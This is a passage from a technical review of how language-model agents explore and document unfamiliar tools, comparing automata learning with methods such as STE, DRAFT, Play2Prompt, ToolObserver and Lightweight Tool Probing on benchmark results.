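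A tool server with 20 states and 30 possible calls could need up to 12,400 queries for the table alone. Calls with different arguments count separately towards k, so `create_order` with 50 items and 100 quantities adds 5,000. Researchers therefore usually choose a short list of representative inputs by hand, as de Ruiter and Poll did. Aarts and colleagues used between 855 and 1,696 queries for each of several bank cards, even though the cards' state machines had only four to eight states. Each query must also start from a fresh system, which is not always possible with a live tool.

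### Why tests cannot replace the teacher

Membership queries are easy to carry out on a real tool by resetting it and sending the calls, but equivalence queries are not, because nobody has a correct state machine to compare with the proposed one. In practice, a testing program takes the teacher's place by sending many sequences of calls and checking whether the tool's responses match the proposed machine's. A mismatch is a counterexample, but a run without mismatches doesn't show that the proposed machine is correct for other sequences.

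If the file API allows only 20 reads each time the file is open, the three-state machine from the example is wrong, but it still correctly predicts runs of up to 20 reads. *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (Mascherbauer and Aichernig, 2026) includes a demonstration that replaces the teacher with 500 random sequences of ten calls. Tests this short could never reveal the limit, because the shortest sequence that does so has 22 calls.

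Mascherbauer and Aichernig proved the properties of L* in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. As long as the system's language is regular and every counterexample is genuine, L* finishes, and its result is never larger than the smallest correct machine. To prove the result correct, they also had to assume that the teacher never approves a wrong machine, a condition that a random tester doesn't meet.

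A finite set of tests can be conclusive if the number of states has a known upper limit, but the set may be enormous. If the system may have up to k more states than the proposed machine, the tests must in the worst case cover every possible sequence of k calls. The file API with the read limit has 23 states, 20 more than the proposed machine. With three different calls available at each step, that makes 3²⁰ sequences, or about 3.5 billion.

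Random tests can still support a weaker conclusion. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) compares equivalence queries with random sampling. If the proposed machine is wrong about at least 1% of the sequences that a random process generates, testing 300 of them has about a 95% chance of exposing an error. But this holds only for sequences from the same process. An agent that reads long files would hit the 20-read limit every day, even if random tests almost never did.

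Finding counterexamples efficiently remains difficult. Smetsers, Moerman and colleagues (2016), in *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing*, combined systematic tests with a fuzzer that mutates earlier inputs, so that each could search where the other had not. Checks on agents' tools face the same difficulty. In tests of ProbeID by Chen and colleagues, two altered tools gave the original answer to every stored probe, so the check accepted them however many probes it used.

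### What language models add and what they lose

RESTler would fail every time it tried to create an order in the shop, because it would send "sampleString" where a date is required. It would therefore never obtain an order number for `get_order`. An engineer would have to add a valid date to its dictionary. A language model can guess a date from the name `delivery_date` and, if the guess fails, read the error "use dd/mm/yyyy", whereas RESTler uses only the fact that the call failed.

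Language models can also handle tools that accept free text. L* needs a finite list of inputs, and no finite list covers every question someone might type into a search tool. A language model can choose a few sensible queries and judge whether the results are relevant, which a status code does not show.

These guesses save many calls. A model that reads "open the file before reading it" can predict most of the state machine without any of the 22 queries. But it may never find out whether a second `open` fails, because few tasks give it a reason to try. L* tests every call in every state it has found, even when the call looks pointless. An agent that explores freely keeps no table of untested combinations and has no rule for when to stop. Its guesses can also leave more behaviour untested, since it is less likely to test what it has already predicted.

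An agent could use both, with a language model suggesting inputs and interpreting responses while an ordinary program keeps the table and chooses the next untested combination. The guarantees would apply to the suggested inputs if the language model classified the responses correctly and something better than a finite set of tests answered the equivalence queries.

### Automata learned from agents' trajectories

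Recent work combines the two approaches differently, by learning state machines from what agents have done. In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) recorded an agent looking for security weaknesses in 12 test machines, with 20 attempts on each. The commands and outputs were far too varied for a learning algorithm, so a language model sorted them into categories, merged categories with similar meanings and labelled every step. Alergia, an established algorithm, then built a Markov chain, a state machine with a probability for each transition.

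The researchers used the results to help a smaller model, which succeeded in 3 of 60 attempts without help. With three kinds of hints based on the Markov chains, it succeeded 1, 5 and 5 times, too few to show a benefit. With a dynamic mode, which also classified steps during the attempt, it succeeded 17 times.

The Markov chains describe the agent's habits as well as the system it worked on. On one machine, the agent found an easy route to its goal but took it immediately in only 30% of cases. Someone who used this chain as documentation might mistake the agent's detours for necessary steps.

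Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, use a much simpler method on twelve public datasets. They reduce each step to a label, such as the tool's name, and treat all points that follow the same label as one state. With |A| different labels, the resulting machine always has |A| + 1 states, including the starting state. The machines for these datasets had between 7 and 43 states, and each takes less than a second to build.

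The machines fitted new trajectories almost perfectly, and on the datasets tested they rejected at least 99.9% of real sequences after their order was shuffled. Statistics based on the machines also helped predict which runs would fail. At best, these predictions ranked a failed run above a successful one 94% of the time. On a customer-service benchmark, a single machine fitted the trajectories of four different language models. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that the tools and tasks shape an agent's behaviour more than the choice of model does.

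Such a machine can still be wrong about a tool, because its state records only the last step. Suppose a database accepts `query` at any time but `commit` only after `begin`. If the trajectories include both `begin, query, commit` and a `query` on its own, the machine will allow `query, commit`, which fails. L* would separate a `query` after `begin` from a `query` without it as soon as it received that sequence as a counterexample.

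Cho and colleagues acknowledge that Gold's result rules out recovering the true state machine from observed runs alone. They prove instead that enough trajectories will reveal every transition that is not too rare. For a coding agent with 51 transitions, each present in at least 1% of trajectories, 693 independent trajectories would include all of them with 95% probability. The guarantee does not cover rarer transitions, and the method deletes most transitions that occur only once. This sensibly removes noise from a summary of typical behaviour, but it can also remove the only record of an unusual tool response.

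## Practising on a new tool with invented tasks

Methods such as ATLAS need trajectories from agents that have already used a tool, and a new tool has none. An agent can produce its own trajectories by inventing user requests and trying to fulfil them with real calls. Three methods work this way. Simulated trial and error (STE) turns the attempts into examples, DRAFT uses them to rewrite the tool's documentation, and Play2Prompt does both.

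### A trial in STE

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs in the Imaginarium*, had a language model practise on each API in a series of trials. For a weather API, a trial runs as follows:

1. The model reads the API's description and invents a request, perhaps a question about tomorrow's humidity in Oslo. The request has to be specific and must not mention the API's name, which a real user would not know. The prompt steers the model towards requests that need only one call.
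2. The model tries to fulfil the request. It writes down a thought, makes a call and reads the response, and it can repeat this until it has made four calls. If the first call returns an error, the model can correct the arguments.
3. The model answers the imaginary user.
4. It reflects on the trial by stating, "Yes" or "No", whether it answered the request successfully.
5. The software stores the trial, and the model invents another request based on what it has just found out.

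Four trials make up an episode, and each API gets 15 episodes.

### Short-term and long-term memory

Short-term memory holds the full trajectories of the trials in the current episode, including every error message, and starts each episode empty. If the weather API rejects "Tuesday" as a date, that error is still in the model's context when it invents the next request.

Long-term memory covers all the episodes, but for each trial it keeps only the request and whether the model judged it successful. It does not record why a trial failed. While the model invents a request, the software adds this list to the context with an instruction to avoid anything too similar, then removes it.

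Wang and colleagues tested a model on a weather API with and without each kind of memory. With short-term memory, the trials covered 16 attributes, including the UV index and the time of sunset, and 78.3% of them succeeded. Without it, the model mostly asked about general conditions and kept giving days of the week, which the API does not support, and the success rate fell to 51.7%. Long-term memory raised the share of trials that asked about a distinct combination of place, time and attribute from 71.7% to 100%.

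### From trials to examples

The software builds each example from the invented request, the last call, its result and the final answer. GPT-4 then removes invalid examples, and ChatGPT paraphrases the rest until each API has about 140 examples. The paraphrases show a model different ways to word a request but add no information about the tool.

The examples can be used for prompting or fine-tuning. For prompting, the software finds the eight examples most similar to the user's request and adds them to the API documentation. For fine-tuning, the team trained models on all of the roughly 7,000 examples and left out the documentation.

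Leaving the documentation out of the prompt makes each request cheaper but also removes details the model may need. For example, one football API accepts the team name "Leeds", which its documentation lists, but a fine-tuned model sent "Leeds United". It might have avoided this error with the list in its prompt. Fine-tuning on new tools can also make a model forget earlier ones, although mixing in old examples largely prevented this.

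### STE's results

The team tested STE on 50 APIs, including search engines, weather services and the WolframAlpha calculator, and used ChatGPT to explore them. They set aside 15 examples per API as test questions, 750 in total, and corrected them by hand where necessary. The table gives the share of questions for which each model chose the right API and the right arguments.

| Model | Without STE | With STE examples in the prompt | Fine-tuned on STE examples |
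|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10.7% | 41.7% | 73.3% |
| Llama-2-13B | 32.7% | 62.9% | 74.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 30.1% | 47.9% | 76.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.5% | 75.6% | Not tested |
| GPT-4 | 60.8% | 76.3% | Not tested |

These models date from 2023, so their absolute scores are now mainly of historical interest. After fine-tuning, the small Mistral model did much better than GPT-4 did when given no examples, and about as well as GPT-4 did with examples.

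Some of Mistral's improvement came from learning to write calls in the correct format. Before fine-tuning, 61.7% of its calls were well-formed, compared with 99.1% afterwards. GPT-4 already had little trouble with the format, so its gain of 15.5 points is better evidence that it learned something about the tools from the examples. With the examples, it chose the right API for 92.8% of the questions, up from 78.1%.

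### What each part of STE contributes

The researchers also removed one part of the exploration at a time, keeping the number of trials the same, and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the resulting examples.

| Exploration | Correct calls |
|---|---|
| Full STE | 73.3% |
| Without execution feedback | 50.5% |
| Without short-term memory | 53.9% |
| Without long-term memory | 59.7% |
| Without self-reflection | 60.1% |

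Execution feedback, meaning the responses and errors from real calls, mattered most. Without it, ChatGPT could not tell when a call was malformed, and some malformed calls ended up in the training examples.

But even the examples made without feedback raised Llama-2-7B from 10.7% to 50.5%, nearly two thirds of the full gain. A weak model can apparently learn a lot from a stronger model's guesses about a tool. Current models would probably gain less, because they can already make similar guesses themselves.

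### The cost of practice

STE runs 15 episodes of four trials for each API, or 60 trials. Each trial allows up to four calls, so STE can make up to 240 calls to one API and 12,000 to all 50. The actual number was probably lower, because a trial that succeeds at the first attempt needs only one call. The exploring model also has to generate text for every request, call, answer and reflection.

The STE experiments used free, fast APIs, most of which only looked up information. By contrast, sixty trials of the shop's `create_order` could place dozens of real orders. STE also runs the same number of trials on every tool, from a simple number translator to a search engine.

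### Doubts about STE's test

Every test question began as a request that ChatGPT invented during exploration. If no trial revealed some behaviour of a tool, that behaviour is missing from the training examples and probably from the test questions. The scores therefore don't measure how much of a tool's behaviour the exploration missed. They still reflect more than memorisation, because the test questions were not among the training examples and long-term memory discouraged near-duplicates.

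The choice of APIs also favoured STE. The team picked 40 of the 50 APIs from a large public marketplace, partly based on how often ChatGPT's calls to them succeeded in a preliminary run. The team would therefore have been less likely to pick tools with misleading documentation.

Finally, the test compared the model's calls with reference calls, without checking whether the user would have received a correct answer. Wang and colleagues explain that many correct answers, such as tomorrow's weather, change from day to day. But matching calls can penalise a reasonable choice. For a question about the causes of climate change, the reference call was a Wikipedia lookup, so GPT-4's Google search counted as wrong.

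In a sample of 30 GPT-4 errors, 11 were hard to judge for reasons like this. If the same share of all its errors were acceptable calls, GPT-4 would have scored about 75% without STE, almost as high as its score with STE. The STE examples may have helped partly by showing which of two suitable APIs the answer key listed as correct.

### DRAFT

STE leaves the documentation unchanged. DRAFT, which Qu, Dai and colleagues (2025) describe in *From Exploration to Mastery*, uses trial calls to rewrite it. In the main experiments, GPT-4o played three roles in each round i:

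1. The explorer writes a request and arguments, eᵢ, based on the current documentation tᵢ₋₁, a suggested direction dᵢ₋₁ and the earlier trials. It then calls the tool and gets the result rᵢ.
2. The analyzer compares eᵢ and rᵢ with the documentation and suggests changes, sᵢ. It also has access to earlier versions, so that it does not repeat old suggestions.
3. The rewriter uses all of this to produce new documentation tᵢ and a direction dᵢ for the next trial.

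In one case, a film database's tool for looking up people had documentation cluttered with notes about past updates. The explorer looked up the person with ID 12345 and received a record with a birthday, a date of death and other fields. The rewriter then described these fields and added an example call.

DRAFT's diversity rule keeps the explorer from repeating itself. The software turns each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with those of all earlier requests. If its similarity to any of them exceeds 0.9, the explorer must discard the request and write another.

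The stopping rule compares the new documentation with the previous version:

Δ = (sim(tᵢ, tᵢ₋₁) + BLEU(tᵢ, tᵢ₋₁)) / 2

Here sim is the similarity of the two embeddings, and BLEU measures how many short sequences of words the two versions share. DRAFT stops when Δ exceeds 0.75, or after five rounds. It makes one trial call per round, so it calls each tool at most five times, compared with STE's limit of 240.

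Qu and colleagues measured how often an agent's calls included the right tools in the right order. With DRAFT's documentation, GPT-4o improved from 71% to 88% on tasks with 54 film APIs, from 28% to 70% with 40 music APIs and from 37% to 51% on harder tasks with many kinds of tools. This measure ignores unnecessary calls and does not check the final answer. A search method that lets the agent abandon a failing path and try another also improved results, reaching 65% on the music tasks.

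On the film tasks, the score fell from 88% to 84% without the diversity rule and to 80% without the stopping rule. More rounds improved the documentation at first but then made it worse, a decline Qu and colleagues attribute to redundant information.

The stopping rule detects only that the documentation has stopped changing, which can happen before it is complete. DRAFT could finish documenting the file API from the previous section without mentioning the limit of 20 reads, because five trials of one call each would never reach it. The documentation it does write seems reliable. Three doctoral students compared old and new documentation in 50 cases and never judged the old version more accurate.

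### Play2Prompt

STE and DRAFT both start with a request, but a model with poor documentation may ask for something the tool cannot do. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PLAY2PROMPT*, reversed the order, so that a model first finds a call that works and then writes a request to match:

1. A generator model guesses the arguments, reads the output or error, reflects and tries again for a fixed number of steps.
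2. For each of up to three valid calls, it writes a request that the call would fulfil, along with an answer.
3. The software scores each example as R = R_q + λR_e. R_q is a rating from 1 to 3 for clarity and coherence. R_e is the negative of the agent's own score on the example, so examples that the agent gets wrong rank higher. The team set λ to 1.
4. The best examples become the starting point for the next round.
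5. In a second search, the generator rewrites the documentation. The software tests each version on the examples and keeps the one with which the agent does best.

The last step is a safeguard missing from DRAFT, which accepts each rewrite without testing it. But Play2Prompt's examples all come from calls that worked during exploration, so they cannot reveal documentation errors about anything those calls did not cover.

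In one case, Play2Prompt corrected outdated documentation that listed `start_date` and `end_date` as required parameters. The tool's actual parameters were `from` and `to`, and both were optional. At first, the generator could not work out the right names from the contradictory errors. Some requests without any dates then succeeded, and it eventually identified the names.

Fang and colleagues tested the method on 310 questions from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark of function calls. Average accuracy rose from 85.9% to 92.9% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 92.4% to 94.9% for GPT-4o. On 790 questions from another benchmark, StableToolBench, the gains were 6.4 points for the Llama model and 2.1 points for GPT-4o.

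The method also helped when the documentation was poorer. When the researchers deleted about half of the parameter descriptions, GPT-3.5's accuracy on BFCL dropped from 87.0% to 77.8%, and Play2Prompt raised it to 87.3%. But for the two Llama models, the gains were slightly smaller than with the full descriptions.

### How later comparisons rate DRAFT and Play2Prompt

Later researchers have tested both methods on newer models, with mixed results. DRAFT's developers reported gains of 12 points or more, but *Towards Robust Tool Use in Agents via Experience-Driven Adaptive Guidance* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found changes of about one point or less. Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested Play2Prompt in *Lightweight Tool Probing*, and Hallinan and colleagues also tested it.

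| Method | Tested by | Model and tasks | Score without the method | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRAFT | Wang, Chen and colleagues | GPT-5 nano, three benchmarks | 70.6% | 71.6% |
| DRAFT | Wang, Chen and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3, three benchmarks | 78.7% | 77.8% |
| DRAFT | Wang, Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, three benchmarks | 74.4% | 75.2% |
| Play2Prompt | Mao and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 800 BFCL tasks with several turns | 41.8% | 46.1% |
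| Play2Prompt | Mao and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, 400 newly written tasks | 36.4% | 36.3% |
| Play2Prompt | Hallinan and colleagues | GPT-5, choosing the best chess engine for each stage of a game | 23.5% | 35.8% |
| Play2Prompt | Hallinan and colleagues | GPT-5-mini, the same chess task | 24.9% | 19.5% |
| Play2Prompt | Hallinan and colleagues | GPT-5, web research with specialised and general search tools | 21.8% | 15.8% |

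DRAFT's average changes were small, but it raised all three models' scores by two to four points on one of the three benchmarks, a version of BFCL. On a test of choosing between tools, it made almost no difference to two models and lowered DeepSeek-V3's score. That test made up about two thirds of all the tasks, so it strongly affects the averages.

Most of Play2Prompt's gain with DeepSeek-V4-Flash came from one of four categories, tasks with a missing parameter, where it raised the score from 32% to 46%. On the basic tasks it did slightly worse than no method. It also used 2.3 times as many tokens (units of text a model processes) as plain tool calling. EasyTool, which condenses documentation without calling any tool, scored higher, at 48.4%.

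Hallinan and colleagues also gave GPT-5 tasks in which the functions had meaningless names and no descriptions. It got 44% of the tasks right with Play2Prompt and 80% with their own method, ToolObserver, which learns from attempts at the actual task. Play2Prompt used about 7.5 times as many tokens for exploration because it practised on hundreds of functions that most of the tasks did not need.

In *DOCSCHISEL* (2026), Lu, Zhang and colleagues report that their documentation led to an average relative increase of 75% in task success over DRAFT and EasyTool. However, their method learned from 1,036 tasks with known solutions, which DRAFT doesn't need. DRAFT was also faster, taking 2.3 minutes per tool compared with 12.7.

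All these comparisons come from teams with a competing method, and a method rarely performs at its best when another team adapts it to a new benchmark. Even so, the newer results suggest that gains from 2024 and 2025 do not carry over reliably to stronger models. DRAFT has still been used outside its own experiments, as part of the search system described in *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025).

### Dependencies between tools

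All three methods practise on one tool at a time, which fails when a tool needs an input that only another tool can supply. A model that practises on the shop's `get_order` alone has to make up order numbers, and if real ones are hard to guess, all 60 trials may end in "order not found". STE would then discard the trials as invalid and have no examples for the tool.

DRAFT's trial with the film database avoided this problem by luck, because 12345 was a real person's ID. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that guessing does not work for long identifiers or for access tokens that come from another tool. Mao and colleagues give the example of a file API with the calls `open(path)` and `read(handle)`. If the documentation does not describe a handle, an agent may pass the file's name to `read`. The agent can learn that this fails by trying `read` alone, but it has to try both calls together to learn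 that `open` returns the handle.

The effects of other tools depend on the situation. In the chess task, an engine that plays endgames well may look mediocre when tested in an opening position. Hallinan and colleagues criticise DRAFT and Play2Prompt for this kind of "isolated unit testing", and Lu and colleagues make a similar objection to DRAFT.

Practising with single tools can still help with tasks that involve several. On BFCL questions that require choosing between tools and making several parallel calls, Play2Prompt raised GPT-3.5's score from 67.5% to 85.0%. But parallel calls do not use each other's results, so these questions do not test the dependency problem. The later comparisons do not isolate it either, because the competing methods also differ from DRAFT and Play2Prompt in what they store and whether they use known solutions.

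Fifty tools form 2,450 ordered pairs, so practising on every pair at 60 trials each would take 147,000 trials, compared with 3,000 for practising on each tool separately. An agent could link tools through shared identifiers, as RESTler does, and practise only on linked pairs. It would still miss dependencies that involve no shared identifier, such as a setting in one tool that changes how another behaves.

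## Turning exploration into documentation or stored examples

Exploring a tool gives an agent a record of calls and responses, which is usually too long to include in the prompt for every later task. DRAFT and Play2Prompt condense this record into a better description of the tool. Another option is to store the responses and show the agent a few relevant ones as it works. A description is short and general, but it can omit or misstate what the tool did. Raw responses preserve exactly what the tool returned, although some details apply only where the agent made the call.

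### OpaqueToolsBench's three environments

Hallinan and colleagues built OpaqueToolsBench to test whether agents can learn poorly documented tools by using them. It has three environments:

- **Function calling.** The agent answers 150 questions from BFCL, each with two to four functions to choose from. The researchers replaced the functions' names with labels such as `function_1` and removed some or all of the documentation. The labels change from question to question, so the agent has to learn its tools afresh each time.
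- **Chess.** The agent doesn't choose moves itself. At each turn it picks one of several chess engines, which then suggests a move. In one version, four engines each play well in one phase of the game and at random in the others. In another, three engines differ only in strength.
- **Web research.** Nine search tools each cover a different part of a fixed collection of documents, such as news or academic papers. A second version adds a tool that searches the whole collection.

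The function-calling tasks represent documentation opacity, and the chess and search tasks are meant to represent intrinsic opacity. The term "intrinsic opacity" fits the search tools better than the chess engines. The researchers could fully describe the opening engine, which plays strongly while at least 26 pieces besides the kings remain and otherwise makes a random legal move. The agent struggles because it has to infer such a rule from the course of a game.

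### How ToolObserver rewrites descriptions

Because ToolObserver learns from attempts at whole tasks, it can pick up dependencies between tools. When many tasks share the same tools, it works in an offline mode:

1. The agent attempts a set of training tasks with the current descriptions, which may be empty at first.
2. An editor model reads the trajectories in batches of ten, together with the correct answers or a score, and writes a candidate description of each tool for each batch. In chess, the score is a strong engine's evaluation of the position after ten moves.
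3. The editor merges the candidates. It keeps patterns that recur across batches, and its instructions treat behaviour found in only one or two batches as probable noise.
4. The agent attempts the tasks again with the new descriptions. In the chess and search experiments, the process ran for at most three rounds.

The merging step protects against flukes, but it can also leave rare behaviour out of the description. If only one batch hit the file API's limit of 20 reads, the merged description would probably omit that limit.

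The function-calling tasks use an online mode instead. The agent attempts a single task, the editor revises the descriptions based on the responses and errors, and the agent tries again, up to ten times or until the editor makes no more changes. The editor never sees the correct answer, which is used only to score the final attempt. An agent could work this way in ordinary use, whereas the offline mode needs tasks with known answers or scores (200 positions for chess and 83 questions for web research).

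### Results on OpaqueToolsBench

ToolObserver beat Play2Prompt 80% to 44% in the version with anonymous functions and no other documentation. In another version, the functions kept their descriptions but lost all information about their parameters. The agents scored zero at first because they kept calling the functions without arguments. ToolObserver raised the score to 86%, close to the 95% agents reached with complete documentation.

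The improvements in chess and web research were mostly much smaller. The table shows the share of turns on which GPT-5 chose the best chess engine and the share of its web research answers that were correct.

| Task | Original descriptions | ToolObserver | Perfect documentation | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, engines for different phases | 23.5% | 40.1% | 64.4% | 41% |
| Chess, engines of different strength | 24.9% | 29.1% | 100% | 6% |
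| Web research, nine search tools | 18.1% | 21.9% | 22.5% | 86% |
| Web research, with the general search tool added | 21.8% | 22.1% | 27.8% | 5% |

The agent did better in play than its result for engines of different strength suggests, because the second-best engine can still beat a weak opponent. Its Elo rating, a measure of chess strength, rose from 1572 to 1756, compared with 2341 when it had perfect documentation.

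The kind of feedback may explain this pattern. A function that receives the wrong arguments usually returns an error at once. A chess engine always returns a legal move, and the harm from a bad move may not appear until several turns later, after the agent has also used other engines.

### Wrong descriptions of the chess engines

Hallinan and colleagues print ToolObserver's learned descriptions beside the true ones. Those of the middlegame and endgame chess engines are roughly right. But ToolObserver described the opening engine as suited to simplified positions, "especially endgames", where it actually plays random moves.

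ToolObserver's descriptions of the three engines that differ only in strength are stranger, because they give each engine a playing style. They recommend the weakest engine for decisive attacks and the strongest for solid defence, so an agent that followed this advice would switch to the weakest engine whenever it saw a chance to win. The editor's instructions may have contributed, since they called for guidance on when to use each tool relative to the others and included a sample description of a playing style.

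The loop had no step that compared these claims with the engines' actual play under controlled conditions. The merging step can remove a claim that appears in only one batch, but not a mistake that the editor makes in most batches.

### How far better descriptions help elsewhere

In *AT-AT*, Ravichandran, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) at Netflix tested ToolObserver on customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, with 30 attempts at each test task. Performance changed by +3.7, −1.1 and +2.2 percentage points respectively, and none of the changes were statistically significant. ToolObserver's analysis cost $16 to $49 for each group of tools, compared with $2 to $11 for the team's own method. However, the team ran ToolObserver only once over existing trajectories, without the repeated exploration that is central to its design.

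AT-AT gives a coding agent past trajectories and lets it edit a tool's code as well as its description. For example, a telecoms tool that returned the data used and the plan's limit could also return the data remaining. On the telecoms tasks, success rose from 29.5% to 36.8% with both kinds of edit, but only to 31.2% with edits to descriptions alone. The description-only version also received less of the trajectories in its prompt, so the test does not isolate the effect of the code edits. Still, it suggests that what a tool returns can matter as much as how its documentation describes it, though an agent cannot change what someone else's tool returns.

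A description that helps one model can harm another. Lu and colleagues added or removed one kind of information at a time, such as parameter types or usage examples, and success changed by 6.3 points on average. For 12 of the 17 kinds, the direction of the effect differed among three models. Their method, DocsChisel, therefore rewrites descriptions for a particular agent and accepts a new version only if the agent does at least as well with it on a separate set of tasks. A similar check could have rejected some of ToolObserver's misleading descriptions, but it requires additional tasks with known answers.

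### Short notes after failures

A more cautious approach keeps the original description and appends corrections. In *I-PTC* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes Python code that calls the tools. The code runs in a persistent session, so the agent can inspect a result and reuse it in a later step.

After each batch of tasks, ten by default, a program collects the errors, the code that caused them and the original descriptions of the tools involved. A language model then writes a note of one or two sentences for each tool, without needing correct answers to the tasks. In the shop, a note might read "`delivery_date` must have the form dd/mm/yyyy". Agents receive these notes in all later batches.

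The notes prevented many errors but did not help agents complete more tasks. Agents caused 82.3 API errors on average when the notes were updated after every task, and 181.3 with a batch size of 100, which left practically no updates during the run. They completed 80.6% of tasks with the frequent updates and 81.8% without them, and token use hardly changed. Agents apparently recovered from most of the errors.

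Further tests with two smaller models gave similar results. In eight comparisons, adding the notes raised the success rate twice, lowered it five times and left it unchanged once. Most of the changes were within normal variation between runs. Fewer failed calls would still be valuable where each call costs money or counts towards a usage limit.

Mao, Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong note may persist and mislead later agents, since the program stores notes without checking them. The notes also miss silent failures, which leave no error to write a note from.

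### Stored responses in Lightweight Tool Probing

Documentation often has little to say about what a tool returns. Of the 14 collections of tool documentation that Lu and colleagues examined, only five explained the meaning of return values and only four gave usage examples. But in a task with several steps, the next call often depends on the last response. Lightweight Tool Probing (LTP), by Mao and colleagues, supplies this missing information by showing agents real responses:

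1. **Probing.** A model reads the documentation and proposes things to find out, such as what a tool requires first, what it changes and how to recover from an error. On BFCL, it explores in 80 episodes, ten for each of eight groups of tools. Each episode starts in a fresh sandbox.
2. **Storage.** Each record is a tuple (f, c, r, δ), where f is the tool, c the call, r the raw response and δ a short description by the model. The description only helps the software find the record later. The bank of records then stays frozen.
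3. **Retrieval.** At each step of a real task, the software ranks the records of the available tools by how many words they share with the conversation. It adds at most three excerpts, with no more than 1,800 characters in total and a warning that all values come from the sandbox.
4. **Execution.** The agent acts in the real environment, where it has to obtain its own identifiers.

LTP needs no correct answers or training, but it needs a resettable sandbox. The probing agent and the task agent use the same model.

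The software never shows the agent a response that contains an error, so no excerpt shows a failed call. LTP is therefore almost the reverse of I-PTC, which learns only from errors. The agent also never sees a helpful message such as "use dd/mm/yyyy", even though it is stored in the bank. However, if the server misinterprets a call, the response may look successful and qualify as an example.

### LTP's results

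On 800 multi-turn BFCL tasks, LTP raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success rate from 41.75% to 49.75%, a net gain of 64 tasks. It used 9% more tokens than plain tool calling, including those spent on probing, which took about as many tokens as 60 ordinary tasks. Among the 797 tasks that Mao and colleagues could compare in detail, 121 changed from failure to success and 58 from success to failure.

A single run could overstate the benefit, so the team built a new bank and ran the comparison three more times. The average gain was 6.3 points, from 37.0% to 43.3%, with a 95% interval of 4.2 to 8.4. The team also wrote 400 new tasks and sealed them before any run. On these, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained 6.2 points and the much smaller Qwen3-8B gained 6.5, which is good evidence that the team did not simply tune the method to BFCL.

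Stronger models gained less on BFCL. GLM-5.3 improved from 54.1% to 58.6% in the original comparison, and Qwen3.5-397B improved from 55.1% to 56.8%. On AppWorld, a benchmark with 457 functions in nine apps, DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved from 13.3% to 20.9%.

EasyTool never calls a tool, yet LTP's success rate is not statistically significantly higher than EasyTool's 48.4%. The success rates alone therefore do not show that an agent has to see real responses to make these gains. LTP's clearer advantage is that it uses fewer tokens than EasyTool, which used about twice as many as plain tool calling.

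### Three gaps between documentation and correct use

A failed task does not show whether the agent never examined a tool, examined it badly, or ignored what it had learned. Mao and colleagues separate these cases with five yes-or-no variables. Each concerns a condition for using a tool correctly, such as `read` needing the handle that `open` returns.

- D = 1 if the agent has seen the tool's documentation.
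- I = 1 if it made a relevant probe.
- Q = 1 if it has usable evidence of the condition from probing.
- O = 1 if a later task gives it an opportunity to apply the condition.
- U = 1 if it then acts correctly.

The three gaps are the rates of failure at successive stages:

G₁ = 1 − Pr(I = 1 | D = 1), never investigated

G₂ = 1 − Pr(Q = 1 | I = 1), no usable evidence

G₃ = 1 − Pr(U = 1 | Q = 1, O = 1), evidence not applied

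Suppose the shop's tools have 40 such conditions. An agent reads all the documentation and investigates 30 of the conditions, so G₁ = 1 − 30/40 = 0.25. It gets usable evidence for 18 of those 30, so G₂ = 1 − 18/30 = 0.40. In later tasks, these 18 conditions matter 60 times and the agent acts correctly 45 times, so G₃ = 1 − 45/60 = 0.25.

The agent has evidence for 18 of the 40 conditions. Halving G₁ would raise this to 21 and halving G₂ would raise it to 24, so in this example better probes would help more than additional ones. Neither would help with the 15 occasions when the agent had the evidence and still acted wrongly.

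G₃ does not isolate the benefit of stored evidence, since an agent may guess correctly, or fail because the software never retrieved the relevant record. Mao and colleagues measured a related but different quantity, which was how many of a task's requirements the agent met with valid calls. On tasks that LTP turned from failure to success, the share of requirements met with correct arguments rose by 0.165 on average.

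For example, one task required the agent to set a travel budget of 15,400 pounds in dollars. The agent obtained the exchange rate both with and without LTP, but it entered the correct 22,000 only with LTP. Without it, the agent set the budget to 15,400.

In tests of changes to LTP's design, the full version scored 44.3%, compared with 36.9% for plain tool calling. Removing the records for half of the functions lowered the score to 41.6%. LTP still scored 43.1% when it called random functions without first proposing what to find out. Among the changes to retrieval, cutting the excerpts from 1,800 to 600 characters lowered the score most, to 39.3%, even though the bank contained the same evidence.

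### Raw responses compared with summaries

To find out what the agent used in the excerpts, Mao and colleagues kept the bank and retrieval method fixed and changed only the text added to the prompt. They cut every version to the same length. They tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the 800 BFCL tasks and Qwen3-8B on the 400 new ones.

| Text added to the prompt | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
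| Nothing | 37.0% | 36.4% |
| Raw calls and responses | 40.0% | 43.0% |
| The same calls without responses | 36.4% | 38.9% |
| Records of other tools | 38.3% | 39.5% |
| The documentation again | 38.7% | 40.0% |
| Faithful summaries of the records | 40.2% | Not reported |
| Usage instructions based on the records | 40.6% | Not reported |
| Short notes written during probing | Not reported | 35.7% |

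Calls without their responses did not help DeepSeek-V4-Flash at all, so the benefit did not come merely from examples of well-formed calls. Careful summaries and instructions worked about as well as the raw calls and responses.

The short notes did much worse, 7.3 points below the raw records. The model wrote them while probing, when it could not know which details a later task would need. Suppose the shop's sandbox returns an order with the delivery date "03/04/2027". A note that `create_order` "returns the order's number, status and delivery date" is true but omits the date format. A careful summary would include the format, which determines the argument of the next call.

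Raw records take more space to convey the same facts, so the equal lengths may have put them at a disadvantage. When both had the usual limit of 1,800 characters, LTP scored 4.5 points higher than summaries. The formatting also differed in that comparison, so the advantage may not come from the raw content alone. Raw records have the practical benefit of not requiring a model to process the whole bank a second time, as summaries do.

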